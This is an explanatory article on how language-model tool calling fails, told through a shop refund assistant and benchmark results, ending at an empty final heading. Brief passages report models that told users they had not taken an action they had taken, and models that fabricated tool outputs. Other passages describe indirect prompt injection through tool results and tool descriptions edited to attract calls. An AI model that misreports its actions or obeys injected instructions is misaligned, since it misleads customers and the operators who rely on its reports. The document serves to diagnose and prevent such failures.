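# Tool-use failures in language models under unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

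## How language models pass information to tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot look up today's exchange rate, read a shop's order book or move money. In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trace the interest in tools to such gaps: knowledge that ends with the training data, weak exact computation and no reliable link to outside systems. Developers fill these gaps by giving the model tools. A tool is any program outside the model that runs at the model's request, such as a calculator, a database or a payment service.

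A layer of ordinary software, the harness, connects the model to its tools. It shows the model which tools are available, runs the ones the model calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model only writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies the values it needs, called arguments.

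The model has to turn the customer's words into arguments for the tool, and the tool's output has to reach the model in a form it can use in its next step. Each point where information passes between user, model and tool is a handoff. A fluent model and a bug-free tool can still produce a wrong refund if information is lost or changed in a handoff.

### One refund, from request to reply

Suppose an online shop's assistant has three tools. `find_order` looks up the customer's past orders, `convert_currency` converts a sum from one currency to another, and `issue_refund` sends money back to a card. A signed-in customer who bought twenty mugs at 8 euros each asks for a refund for "a dozen mugs" to the card ending 0417. The shop's refund system works in US dollars.

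Along with the customer's message, the harness gives the model a tool listing: the name, description and schema of every available tool. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which arguments a tool accepts and of what type. Here is the entry for `issue_refund`, laid out as in the Model Context Protocol, a published standard for connecting models to tools:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
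  "description": "Send money back to a customer's card.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id":   { "type": "string" },
      "quantity":   { "type": "integer",
                      "description": "Number of items to refund" },
      "amount_usd": { "type": "number",
                      "description": "Total refund in US dollars" },
      "card_last4": { "type": "string",
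                      "description": "Last four digits of the card" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "quantity", "amount_usd", "card_last4"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model receives all this as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the company's servers insert the definitions into the model's instructions "in a syntax the model has been trained on". OpenAI (2025) published this syntax, called harmony, for its openly downloadable gpt-oss models. The schema becomes a list of typed function definitions, with each argument's description in a comment on the line above it. The model's context, the text it works from, now contains this list and the customer's message.

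The model needs the order first, so it writes a call to `find_order` with "mugs" as the search term. In the harmony format, a call is a short passage that names the tool and gives the arguments in JSON, a common notation for structured data. A special marker ends the passage, and text generation stops there. The harness parses the passage, separating the tool's name from the arguments, and runs the matching tool. The tool result is order B-2291, for twenty mugs at 8.00 euros each. The harness adds this result to the context and starts the model again on the whole text, including the listing, the customer's message, the model's call and the new result.

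Twelve mugs at 8 euros come to 96 euros. The model calls `convert_currency` with that sum, and at a rate of 1.10 the tool returns 105.60 dollars. Only now does the model have everything it needs for the third call:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "B-2291",
    "quantity": 12,
    "amount_usd": 105.60,
    "card_last4": "0417"
  }
}
```

The refund tool runs and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a sentence telling the customer that the refund is on its way. Because the model has made no further tool call, the harness shows the sentence and stops. Anthropic describes the harness as essentially a loop that keeps running tools as long as the model's output ends in a request for one.

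Two of the four values in that last call, the 12 and the 0417, came from the customer's sentence. The order number came from the first tool result and the amount from the second. The model itself passed each value into the call. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the example of a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, and the model has to supply that identifier in every later call because the protocol keeps no session linking the calls.

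The card number also shows that a field's type in the schema can determine whether the model can pass the correct value. The JSON standard, as quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2023), forbids leading zeros in numbers. If the developer had declared `card_last4` as a number, the model could not have written 0417 in valid JSON. The nearest valid value is 417, which matches no card's last four digits. Declaring the field as text avoids the problem.

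### Misrouting

Misrouting is a handoff in which information goes to the wrong tool, arrives altered, is left out, or is wrongly accepted when it comes back. It can happen during any of the three jobs that *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) assigns to a tool-calling system: selecting a tool, supplying structured arguments and interpreting what the tool returns.

At the first stage, the model chooses the wrong tool. The customer asks how much a refund for a dozen mugs would be, and the model calls `issue_refund` instead of `find_order`, making a payment when the customer only asked a question. In systems with hundreds or thousands of tools, the mistake can happen before the model chooses. *BiasBusters* describes a common arrangement in which a search program first narrows the catalogue to a shortlist. If the right tool is not on the shortlist, the model cannot choose it.

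Next, the model fills in the arguments, both in the example and in the pipeline that *BiasBusters* (2025) describes. Even with the right tool, it can enter the wrong values. It might turn "a dozen" into 10, or skip the conversion and write 96 in the field for dollars.

The third stage is reading the result. If `convert_currency` returns both the exchange rate and the converted sum, the model may mistake the rate for the sum, and the customer gets 1.10 dollars. If `issue_refund` returns the status "pending", the assistant may tell the customer that the money has arrived.

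A failure may show up at a later stage than the one where it began, so Zheng and colleagues distinguish the symptom of a failed call from its source. If `find_order` returns two orders and the model picks the wrong one, the error occurs when the model reads the list of orders. However, the log will show an `issue_refund` call with a bad order number, which looks like a problem with arguments.

Even a well-built tool usually can't correct such errors, because it never receives the customer's sentence. `issue_refund` receives only four values, so given a quantity of 10 and the matching amount, it will refund ten mugs without malfunctioning. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early design for routing questions from a language model to tools, reports that when a calculator did the arithmetic, every remaining error was in the input the calculator received.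 The model also has only part of the information, since it receives the schema and the result but, as Anthropic notes, never the code that connects them.

A tool can refuse a call that contradicts its records, such as a refund for 30 mugs on an order of 20, but a refund for 10 would pass this check even if the correct number were 12. Enforcing the schema has the same limit. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* feature guarantees that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a fixed list of options, but 10 and 12 are both integers, so checking against the schema would not catch the error.

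### Loud and quiet failures

Whether a failure is visible matters a lot to someone running such a system. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls a failure loud when the tool returns an explicit error and quiet when the call succeeds but returns a well-formed, incorrect value. Kraishan applies these terms to tool results, but they fit the arguments of a call equally well.

Suppose the model copies the customer's words and writes "a dozen" in the `quantity` field. The schema requires an integer, so the tool rejects the call and returns an error message. The Model Context Protocol recommends that the harness pass such errors to the model, which can then correct the value and try again. The second attempt contains 12, and the refund goes through with only a short delay.

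Now suppose the model writes 10, with 88 dollars as the amount. The call satisfies the schema, the refund tool accepts it, and the confirmation looks like any other. The customer is 17.60 dollars short, but the log records a success, so an operator who counts error messages will find none. Someone has to compare the refund with the original request to find the mistake, and in practice it may be the customer who does this.

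Some quiet failures occur because a model guesses a missing value. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* cautions that its smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters". If the customer had not mentioned a card, a call without `card_last4` would have returned an error, and asking the customer would have supplied the digits. A plausible guess would have avoided the error without establishing which card was correct.

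### Inputs unlike the training data

Models make these mistakes more often on some inputs than on others. A language model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training examples are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that is rare or absent in that distribution.

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model will meet the same distribution in use as in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, sets out what happens when that assumption fails. Call the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q. Then

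error under Q = error under P + (error under Q − error under P).

A test on fresh examples from P measures the first term but not the bracket, which may be close to zero or very large depending on how Q relates to P. For a language model, Q changes whenever new tools, users or styles of request arrive, and in a working shop they arrive constantly.

People judge the size of a change in wording by its effect on meaning, but a language model processes text as a sequence of fragments called tokens. "Twelve", "12" and "a dozen" mean the same thing but are different sequences. A rewording that seems trivial to a person can therefore give the model a sequence with few precedents in its training. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses the example of a question about whether an item's price lies between two bounds, with a lira sign in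 place of the dollar sign. The substitution makes the text more unusual without changing the comparison of numbers.

Format matters in the same way, even when the content stays fixed. If a harness gives a gpt-oss model the tool listing in a layout other than harmony, the model gets the same information in an unfamiliar form. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that this will at least make function calling worse. Anthropic used the schemas of a handful of tools in training, and it reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. It gives no figures, but any difference between tools with identical functions would be hard to explain except by familiarity or the quality of their descriptions.

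Outsiders can seldom tell whether a particular input is out of distribution, which limits the concept's usefulness. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty for models trained on enormous amounts of text. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, add that nobody knows the true distribution of natural language, so researchers have to use indirect measures of how far two collections of text differ. The boundary is also not sharp. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), large models cope with mild shifts but can degrade abruptly under severe ones. Because almost any failure can be made to fit the label "out of distribution", it is a poor explanation after the fact, though the risk of such failures is a good reason to test unfamiliar wordings before customers use them.

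Unfamiliar inputs can be accidental or deliberate. *At the Edge of Understanding* treats typing errors as out of distribution, along with jailbreak prompts, which are messages written to get round a model's safety training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also counts adversarial examples among the shifts that models face in production. Deliberate inputs hit weak spots more often than accidental ones, such as a customer mistyping "dozen", because an attacker can try one version after another and keep whichever works.

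Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the shop assistant refund too much. Ordinary customers will trigger this fault about once in 10,000 requests, and the shop may decide to absorb the loss. But an attacker who tries n wordings at random finds at least one that works with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent after 10,000 attempts and 95 per cent after 30,000. An attacker who learns from near misses should need fewer attempts. The attacker can then reuse the wording on every order until someone notices. Attackers can also reach the assistant without writing to it, through indirect prompt injection. The hostile instructions are then in data that the model reads, such as a delivery note that `find_order` returns, and may be in ordinary English.

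## Deciding whether to call a tool, and which one

Before the model writes any arguments, it has to decide whether the request needs a tool, whether a suitable tool exists, and, if several look suitable, which one fits. The model rarely states these decisions, so an observer usually has to infer them from the call it makes or fails to make.

Suppose the shop gives its assistant a fourth tool, `refund_status`, for customers who are waiting for their money:

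```json
{
  "name": "refund_status",
  "description": "Report the state of an earlier refund.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

A model can answer "What is your refund policy?" without a tool if the policy is already in its context. If a customer wants a refund as store credit, the model needs a tool that the shop doesn't have, because `issue_refund` pays only to cards. The correct response is abstention, which means declining to call a tool, or asking the user, when no correct call is possible. If the customer asks "Where is my refund?", the model should call `refund_status` rather than `issue_refund`, although both names contain "refund".

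If the model calls `issue_refund` for a customer whose refund is already on its way, the shop may pay twice. This is much worse than the opposite mistake, calling `refund_status` for a customer who wants a new refund, which wastes a lookup. *FAMA* (2026), which catalogues the errors of open models in interactive tool use, describes a similar mix-up in which the model processes a return when the customer wants an exchange, even though the context makes the intention clear enough.

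### Skipped and unnecessary calls

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models call tools when they should, using 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool. The tool is a mock-up, and the value it returns, such as a company's share price, contradicts the one a model would probably remember or guess, so an answer from memory is easy to recognise. The other 250 are controls, in which the model has the same tools but should answer without using them.

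Each failed run gets a label. "Tool-skip" means the model made no valid call when it needed one. "Result-ignore" means it called the tool but left the returned data out of its answer. "Output-fabrication" means it added invented details to what the tool had returned. "Unnecessary tool use" applies to the control tasks. A rule-based program and two language models label every run independently, and the majority label is used.

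The best of the 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result faithfully in 86.33 per cent of the tasks that needed a tool. Soni treats the top few models as a leading group because their margins of error overlap. Grok skipped the call in 11.80 per cent of these tasks, which accounted for most of its failures. In 18 of the 19 models, skipped calls were more common than the two kinds of post-call failure combined.

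On the control tasks, 17 of the 19 models made an unnecessary call at most 1.61 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in 98.39 per cent of these tasks, and Llama-3.1-70B in 77.73 per cent. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as Llama-3.1-70B, made no unnecessary calls, so size alone doesn't explain the problem. Soni attributes it to the model family and its training. Developers can detect it only if their tests include requests that don't need a tool.

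These rates may somewhat overstate the models' ability. Soni's prompts specified when to call a tool and when to answer directly, and each task was a single request with no earlier conversation. A shop assistant often has to work out for itself, several messages into a conversation, that an order it looked up earlier may have changed.

### Tools lost before the model chooses

The shop has four tools, but a software assistant that fixes reported bugs may have about 1,200 from GitHub's documentation alone (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025, *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*). Showing a model every tool can harm its work, so large systems show it only a shortlist. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents in large collections of connected tools, several models completed fewer tasks as the number of irrelevant tools grew.

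The search program that shortlists tools compares the request with each tool's description. Some programs count shared words, and others compare numerical representations of meaning. Suppose a customer of the shop writes "Where is my money?" The description of `issue_refund` contains the word "money", but the description of `refund_status` shares no words with the question. A keyword search that keeps only the best match will give the model `issue_refund`, which pays out money, instead of `refund_status`, which could answer the question.

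*Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) reports a case in which a keyword search missed the right tool because the request shared no keywords with the tool's name. The request was for an emotion analysis system for phone calls to a Russian telecom company, and the right tool was a Russian speech-emotion model. The tool-selection system chose a generic customer-satisfaction scorer instead.

The two steps multiply. *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (2026) scores a routing system as

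overall accuracy = share of requests whose shortlist contains a right tool × accuracy on those requests.

If the search returns the right tool for 90 per cent of requests, and the model picks that tool 95 per cent of the time when it is returned, the system chooses correctly for 85.5 per cent of requests. A test that always includes the right tool in the list would give a score of 95 per cent.

Search is not always the weak point. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, the search program found the needed tool in 92.43 per cent of single-step checks. The same model did much worse on the full tasks, which the paper attributes mainly to problems with planning and keeping track of progress. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* found that searching was better on its large benchmarks, but showing the full list of tools matched or beat searching on the small ones. The shop has only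 four tools, so it has no reason to search.

When a model has to search for tools, it can be allowed to search more than once. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) prompts the model to check the displayed tools' inputs and outputs first, with the warning that "a suggestive name alone is insufficient". If none of the tools can advance the task, the model describes the one missing operation and searches again. Without that option, the model can't distinguish a tool that the search missed from one that never existed, because in both cases it sees only tools that don't serve the request.

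### When no suitable tool exists

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built two tests of this situation from 296 tools. In one, the model has no tools, and the user makes a request that only a tool could answer, such as the current time in a particular village. In the other, the model has a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that it can't help. A language model judge counts a failure if the tested model invents a tool or uses the irrelevant one.

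Four experiments tested whether training a model to reason makes these failures more common. The first used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a reward strengthens the successful ones. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tool-use tasks that required it to write out its reasoning before each call. It became much better at the tasks, but its rate of invented calls rose from 34.8 to 90.2 per cent when no tools were available, and it failed every time when given an irrelevant tool.

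The second experiment tested whether failures had risen simply because the model had learned to call tools at every opportunity. The model was trained on GSM8K, a set of math problems that involve no tools, and failures on both tests rose again as its math improved.

The third experiment compared existing models. Versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, invented calls more often than ordinary versions. The Qwen3 models also invented calls more often with their "thinking" mode switched on, but the size of the increase varied a lot. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, thinking raised the failure rate from 36.2 to 56.8 per cent when the model was given an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent, or about four more cases out of 296, when it was given no tools.

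In the fourth experiment, Yin and colleagues repeated the tool-use training without the written reasoning. The table gives the results, along with those of two attempted remedies. The last column is the score on the tool-use tasks themselves, where higher is better.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failures, no tool (%) | Failures, irrelevant tool (%) | Task score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
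| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is suggestive, but the version with reasoning also learned far more, as its task score shows. Some of the gap in failures may therefore come from how much the training changed the model, regardless of method.

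The most important practical finding is that ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. After training, the model's instruction-following scores fell by less than three points, and its score on a separate multi-turn tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5 per cent. The trained model almost never abstained, but a developer choosing between the two versions on those scores would have picked it.

The first remedy, a prompt telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given, barely helped. The second, preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, cut the failures substantially but lost about half of the gain in task score. Even then, the model failed more often than it had before any of the training. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from testing two remedies on one small model.

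### Abstention in newer models

Later results suggest that the larger commercial models don't fail at such extreme rates. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, so that the model should act in one and abstain in the other. A model earns credit for a pair only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

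Of the eight reasons for abstaining in this benchmark, models handled a lack of suitable tools best, scoring 67 per cent on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each abstained correctly on every task of this kind whose solvable version they had completed. Newer versions of a model did not always score higher. GPT-5 scored 72.8 per cent, GPT-5.1 scored 40.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 75.4.

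Abstention remained difficult overall. The best overall score was 59.5 per cent. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the versions that called for action and 59.1 per cent of those that called for restraint. They did worst when evidence conflicted. Models apparently detect a missing tool more easily than a problem with a request for which a tool exists.

It is unsettled whether more reasoning still makes matters worse. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of instructions to robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings, but its task was to judge an image and an instruction, not to choose among listed tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case where reasoning helped. Without thinking, a model called a video tool that didn't exist and kept retrying until it ran out of turns. With thinking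 enabled, it noticed that the tool was missing and found another approach. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a possible explanation for the mixed results, which is that training that combines worked examples with reinforcement learning can make models invent things less, while either method alone tends to make them invent more. Yin and colleagues added only reinforcement learning to a finished model, so their results may reflect the kind of training that increases invention.

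Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, blames the incentives. Several of the best-known benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, while a random guess on a four-choice question scores a quarter of a point on average. Training on GSM8K similarly rewards only a correct number, so the model learns to always produce a number. This would explain why mathematics training led to invented tool calls, but it is still a conjecture because Yin and colleagues didn't train a comparison model that was rewarded for declining.

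The arithmetic of the incentive is simple. Let p be the probability that a call is correct, b the benefit of a correct call and c the cost of a wrong one, and let abstaining be worth zero. Calling is worthwhile on average only if

p × b − (1 − p) × c > 0, that is, if p > c / (b + c).

When wrong calls carry no penalty, as on a benchmark that counts only successes, the threshold is zero and the model should always call. For the shop, suppose a correct call to either refund tool is worth 10. A mistaken `refund_status` lookup might carry a penalty of 1, so the model should call the tool whenever it is more than about 9 per cent sure. If the penalty for a mistaken payment is 40, the model should be at least 80 per cent sure before calling `issue_refund`.

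Models don't seem to make this distinction on their own. Liu and colleagues found that models abstained correctly about as often when the task would change something (58.5 per cent) as when it only involved finding information (61.8 per cent). The harness may therefore have to apply the stricter threshold. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small trainable filter that estimates the model's uncertainty and blocks doubtful calls without changing the model. It also proposes penalising wrong calls when scoring agents, which would give developers a reason to use such a filter.

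### Choosing between similar tools

If the model has been given a suitable tool, the remaining risk is that it calls a similar one instead. Using a search program to select which tools the model sees increases this risk, even when the search finds the right tool, because the tools that best match a request also tend to resemble one another.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor measured the effect of adding related tools, using 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. They added about three tools to each request's list, raising the average from 2.7 to 5.6. All nine models made fewer correct calls, with net losses of 2 to 15 out of 200. For example, when asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, one model with the longer list fetched the whole league table instead of using the tool that looks up a single team. Some models chose the wrong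 tool, while others chose the right one but filled in the wrong values. The losses were small, so the exact proportions of these errors are based on a handful of calls per model.

The same models' scores fell much further, by between 14 and 35 correct calls out of 200, when the list stayed the same and the user's request was reworded. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor traced 70 to 90 per cent of the errors to argument values that didn't match the answer key, and concluded that most were caused by the scoring. For example, when a request for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" was reworded to say "Miami,FL", the models entered "Miami, FL". Any person would accept that, but the key listed only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

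If all those mismatches were false alarms, the real loss from rewording would be roughly one to ten calls in 200, similar to the loss from adding similar tools. Some were probably errors, so the true loss may be higher. The study used models from early 2025 and checked the written calls without running them. The scoring problem applies to newer models too, since scoring against an incomplete answer key will also count some of their correct calls as wrong.

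#### The influence of descriptions

The wording of tool descriptions also affects which of several similar tools a model chooses. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited tool descriptions in several ways and measured how often models used the edited versions when the originals were also available. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as the originals. If every request goes to one of the two versions, a tenfold preference gives the edited one about 91 per cent of the calls. Faghih and colleagues also tested the edits against each other and extended the comparison to 17 models to see how the effects varied.

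*BiasBusters* examines in more detail what drives the choice, using ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and 100 requests for each group. Each request runs five times, with the list rotated so that each tool comes first once. An unbiased model would give each tool a fifth of the calls. The bias score is the share of calls that would have to move to reach an even split, calculated once across tools and once across list positions, then averaged. Scores for the seven models tested ranged from about 25 to 38 per cent.

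The researchers then replaced tool names with random strings, shuffled names among tools, scrambled tool or argument descriptions, and swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools. Changing the descriptions reliably changed which tools the models chose, and the strongest predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request in meaning. When no tool stood out, models relied more on position and favoured tools near the top of the list.

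All this happens because the model chooses from a listing that usually has no record of how often a tool fails, how fast it is or whether its results are right. Two tools that behave identically look different if their descriptions differ, and a broken tool with a good description looks fine. Whoever writes the description supplies nearly all the evidence for the choice, and the model can't check a claim such as "most accurate" before calling the tool. An attacker can exploit this, and a tool added after launch can also accidentally draw calls away from an older one that still works.

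*BiasBusters* proposes filtering the list down to the relevant tools and then choosing among them at random. This is sensible for five equivalent weather services but dangerous for the two refund tools. If both passed the filter, half the customers asking about a late refund would trigger a new payment.

#### Rewriting the shop's listing

The shop needs descriptions that separate its tools by what they do. The current text for `issue_refund`, "Send money back to a customer's card", is accurate but doesn't rule out a customer who is asking where the money is. A better pair might read:

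- `issue_refund`: "Start a new payment to a customer's card. Do not use this for questions about a refund already made."
- `refund_status`: "Check whether a refund already made is pending, paid or failed. Use this when a customer asks where their money is. Moves no money."

The second description now contains words that customers use, which helps both keyword search and the model. Each description also distinguishes its tool from the other. The new wording still needs to be tested on pairs of similar requests that need different tools, such as "I'd like my refund" and "Where's my refund?"

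Some requests will stay ambiguous no matter how good the tool descriptions are. "I still haven't had my refund for the mugs" could come from a customer whose payment is late or one whose refund nobody started. A wrong lookup does little harm compared with a wrong payment, so the model can call `refund_status` first and, if it finds no earlier refund, ask the customer before paying.

### What to look for in logs

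To diagnose these failures, the log should keep, for each request, the customer's words, the tools shown to the model in their order, the model's raw output, the calls that ran and the final reply. A log of executed calls alone is not enough, because several of these failures involve no executed call.

When a model skips a call it needed, its reply contains facts it had no way of knowing. If the assistant writes "Your refund was paid on Tuesday" and no `refund_status` call ran in that conversation, the date is invented. Soni found two models that made no clean calls on tasks that needed them, yet in several cases their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. For one of these models, part of the reason may have been that the harness failed to recognise its calls. The raw output shows whether the model wrote a call that the harness dropped or wrote no call at all.

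Calls to invented tools are easier to detect than calls to real but irrelevant ones, because the harness can reject and count any call whose tool name isn't in the listing. Repeated identical rejected calls suggest that the model isn't adjusting to the error. A call to a real but irrelevant tool produces no such error, so someone has to compare a sample of requests with the resulting calls. The sample should include requests that needed no tool and others that no tool could serve. If the assistant made a call for nearly all of these, it has the same tendency that Soni saw in the Llama models.

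When the wrong tool ran, the recorded shortlist helps locate the fault. If the right tool was missing from the shortlist, the search program or the wording it relies on needs attention. If the right tool was on it, the model didn't choose it. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* describes a case where the user named the right tool and the search ranked it third, but the system still promoted a generic alternative.

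For the shop, the most useful alarm is one that flags a second `issue_refund` call for the same order, especially when the customer's message was a question. Not every such call will be an error, since a customer may return twelve mugs one week and three the next. If the split between `issue_refund` and `refund_status` calls changes suddenly but what customers are asking does not, that is a reason to check whether someone has edited a tool description or reordered the tool list.

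Replies also need checking against actions. Liu and colleagues found 115 runs in which a model took an action and then told the user it hadn't, or did the equivalent when the request was only for information. These were 2.6 per cent of the runs in which the model should have abstained, but GPT-5.1 did it in about one in ten of those where the action would change something. In the shop's log, this would be a completed `issue_refund` call followed by a message in which the assistant says it needs more details before it can refund anything.

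## Turning a request into exact arguments

In May 2022, Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs published an early measurement of how well a language model fills in a tool's arguments. In their system, Jurassic-X, the model read a question such as "How much is 58 plus 12?" and sent the numbers and the operation to a calculator. All of the system's wrong answers came from errors in the arguments the model sent.

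The model had 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Karpas and colleagues kept these fixed and used prompt tuning, which here meant learning ten artificial tokens to put before every question. They generated the questions from a small set of templates, such as "How much is {x} plus {y}?" and "What is the sum of {x} and {y}?" This let them train on one kind of question and test on another that differed in a known way. The table gives some of the results.

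| Training questions | Test questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Addition of one-digit numbers | Addition of nine-digit numbers | 100 |
| Numbers in words | Numbers in digits | 98.7 |
| Numbers in digits | Numbers in words | 15.6 |
| One operation | "How much is the sum of 4 times 8 and 2?" and similar | 99.6 |
| One operation | "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" and similar | 1.0 |

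After training on 40 pairs of single digits, the model passed numbers to the calculator without a mistake, even when they had nine digits. Without a calculator, GPT-3 got 80.4 per cent of three-digit additions right but only 9.3 per cent of five-digit ones.

Models trained on numbers written as digits did much worse when the numbers were spelled out, but models trained on spelled-out numbers had little trouble with digits. A likely reason is that a model trained on digits can succeed by copying them, so it never learns to convert words into numbers, as a model trained on words must.

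The last two questions in the table both ask for 2 plus 4 × 8, which is 34. The model's training data included "the sum of" and "the product of", but never one inside the other. Karpas and colleagues link the failure to this nesting. They acknowledge an exception, "the sum of A and the ratio between B and C", which is built the same way but which the model answered correctly 78.4 per cent of the time. In 22 of 29 types of two-operation question, a model trained on other two-operation questions scored above 90 per cent, so the failures were concentrated in a few wordings.

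Changing "12" to "twelve" affected this model far more than going from one-digit to nine-digit numbers, though a person would consider it the smaller change. A developer who tested only with digits would have seen near-perfect scores and released a system that failed on most numbers written as words. The results also depended on chance. When the model was trained on "How much is {x} over {y}?" and tested on "The ratio of {x} and {y} is", it averaged 72.7 per cent over a few training runs, with a standard deviation of 46.5 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong while others went well.

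Models have improved since then, and current ones read "twenty-seven" without special training. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 656 cases in areas such as customer service and healthcare. Single actions were usually correct once the model had gathered the facts it needed. Even so, on tasks that called for exactly one action, the best combination of model and harness succeeded only 61.1 per cent of the time. In many failures, the model acted before it had enough facts or gave up looking for them. These models rarely misread a number, but they can still fill in a value before they have established it.

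### Five kinds of argument failure

Real tools take many kinds of arguments besides numbers. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) compiled a broader list of failures from the call records of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for tool use. Three annotators sorted the failures and revised the categories until they agreed almost perfectly. They settled on five, shown here with examples from the shop.

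| Kind of failure | Example | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The refund call has no `card_last4` | Yes, if the field is required |
| Redundant information | The model limits an order search to this year, although the customer gave no date | No, if the tool accepts dates |
| Hallucinated name | The model writes `card_number` instead of `card_last4` | Yes, if the schema forbids extra fields |
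| Task deviation | The call refunds 10 mugs instead of 12 | No |
| Specification mismatch | The model writes "a dozen" as the quantity, or "417" as the card | "A dozen", yes; "417", only if the schema sets a format |

Redundant information can cause errors. A customer who bought the mugs last December, for example, would hear that the order doesn't exist. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when the company launched web search for Claude, the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results. A better tool description fixed the problem.

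Xiong and colleagues then tested what causes these failures. For each of four models, they took 600 runs with correct calls and altered something the model reads. Of the 15 alterations, six changed the tool's documentation, four the user's request and five the output of earlier tools. Applying each alteration to every run gave 9,000 altered runs per model. A run failed if its arguments differed from the original ones. For three of the alterations, the table shows how often the difference was a task deviation, meaning a value that no longer fitted the request.

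| Model | Request loses its last detail (%) | Documentation gives wrong types (%) | Earlier output changes its naming style (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.8 | 46.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 49.0 | 20.2 |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2 | 37.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 44.3 | 14.2 | 6.8 |

The last column is a rough baseline. Writing a field name as `orderId` instead of `order_id` shouldn't change what a model does, but GPT-3.5-Turbo made a different call about one time in five. Much of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. After subtracting this baseline, removing a detail from the request still has an effect of 30 to 55 points.

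When a request is missing a detail, the model should usually ask for it. Xiong and colleagues report that the models tended to make up a value and call the tool anyway. Some avoided this when they could infer the value from the rest of the request, such as the code "ja" from "Japanese language". In other cases, the model found another tool that could look up the missing detail.

Wrong types in the documentation caused specification mismatches in 20 to 24 per cent of runs for every model, while no other alteration caused them in more than 8 per cent. Models evidently follow the declared type even when it is wrong. The incorrect values also tended to stay close to the correct ones. Between 29 and 58 per cent of them overlapped heavily with the original text, compared with 4 to 12 per cent when the request had lost a detail. When the type was wrong, the model still had the correct value and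 changed it to fit the type, whereas when a detail was missing it had to invent a value.

The rate of hallucinated names stayed under 4 per cent whatever the researchers altered, and Xiong and colleagues attribute these errors to the models themselves. More than half of the failed runs showed several kinds of failure at once.

All four models are now old, and the tests covered only single requests in English, so the failure rates are weak evidence about a current system. The five categories are still useful for sorting a log, and the effect of a wrong type is easy to test on any new model.

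### What a stricter schema can catch

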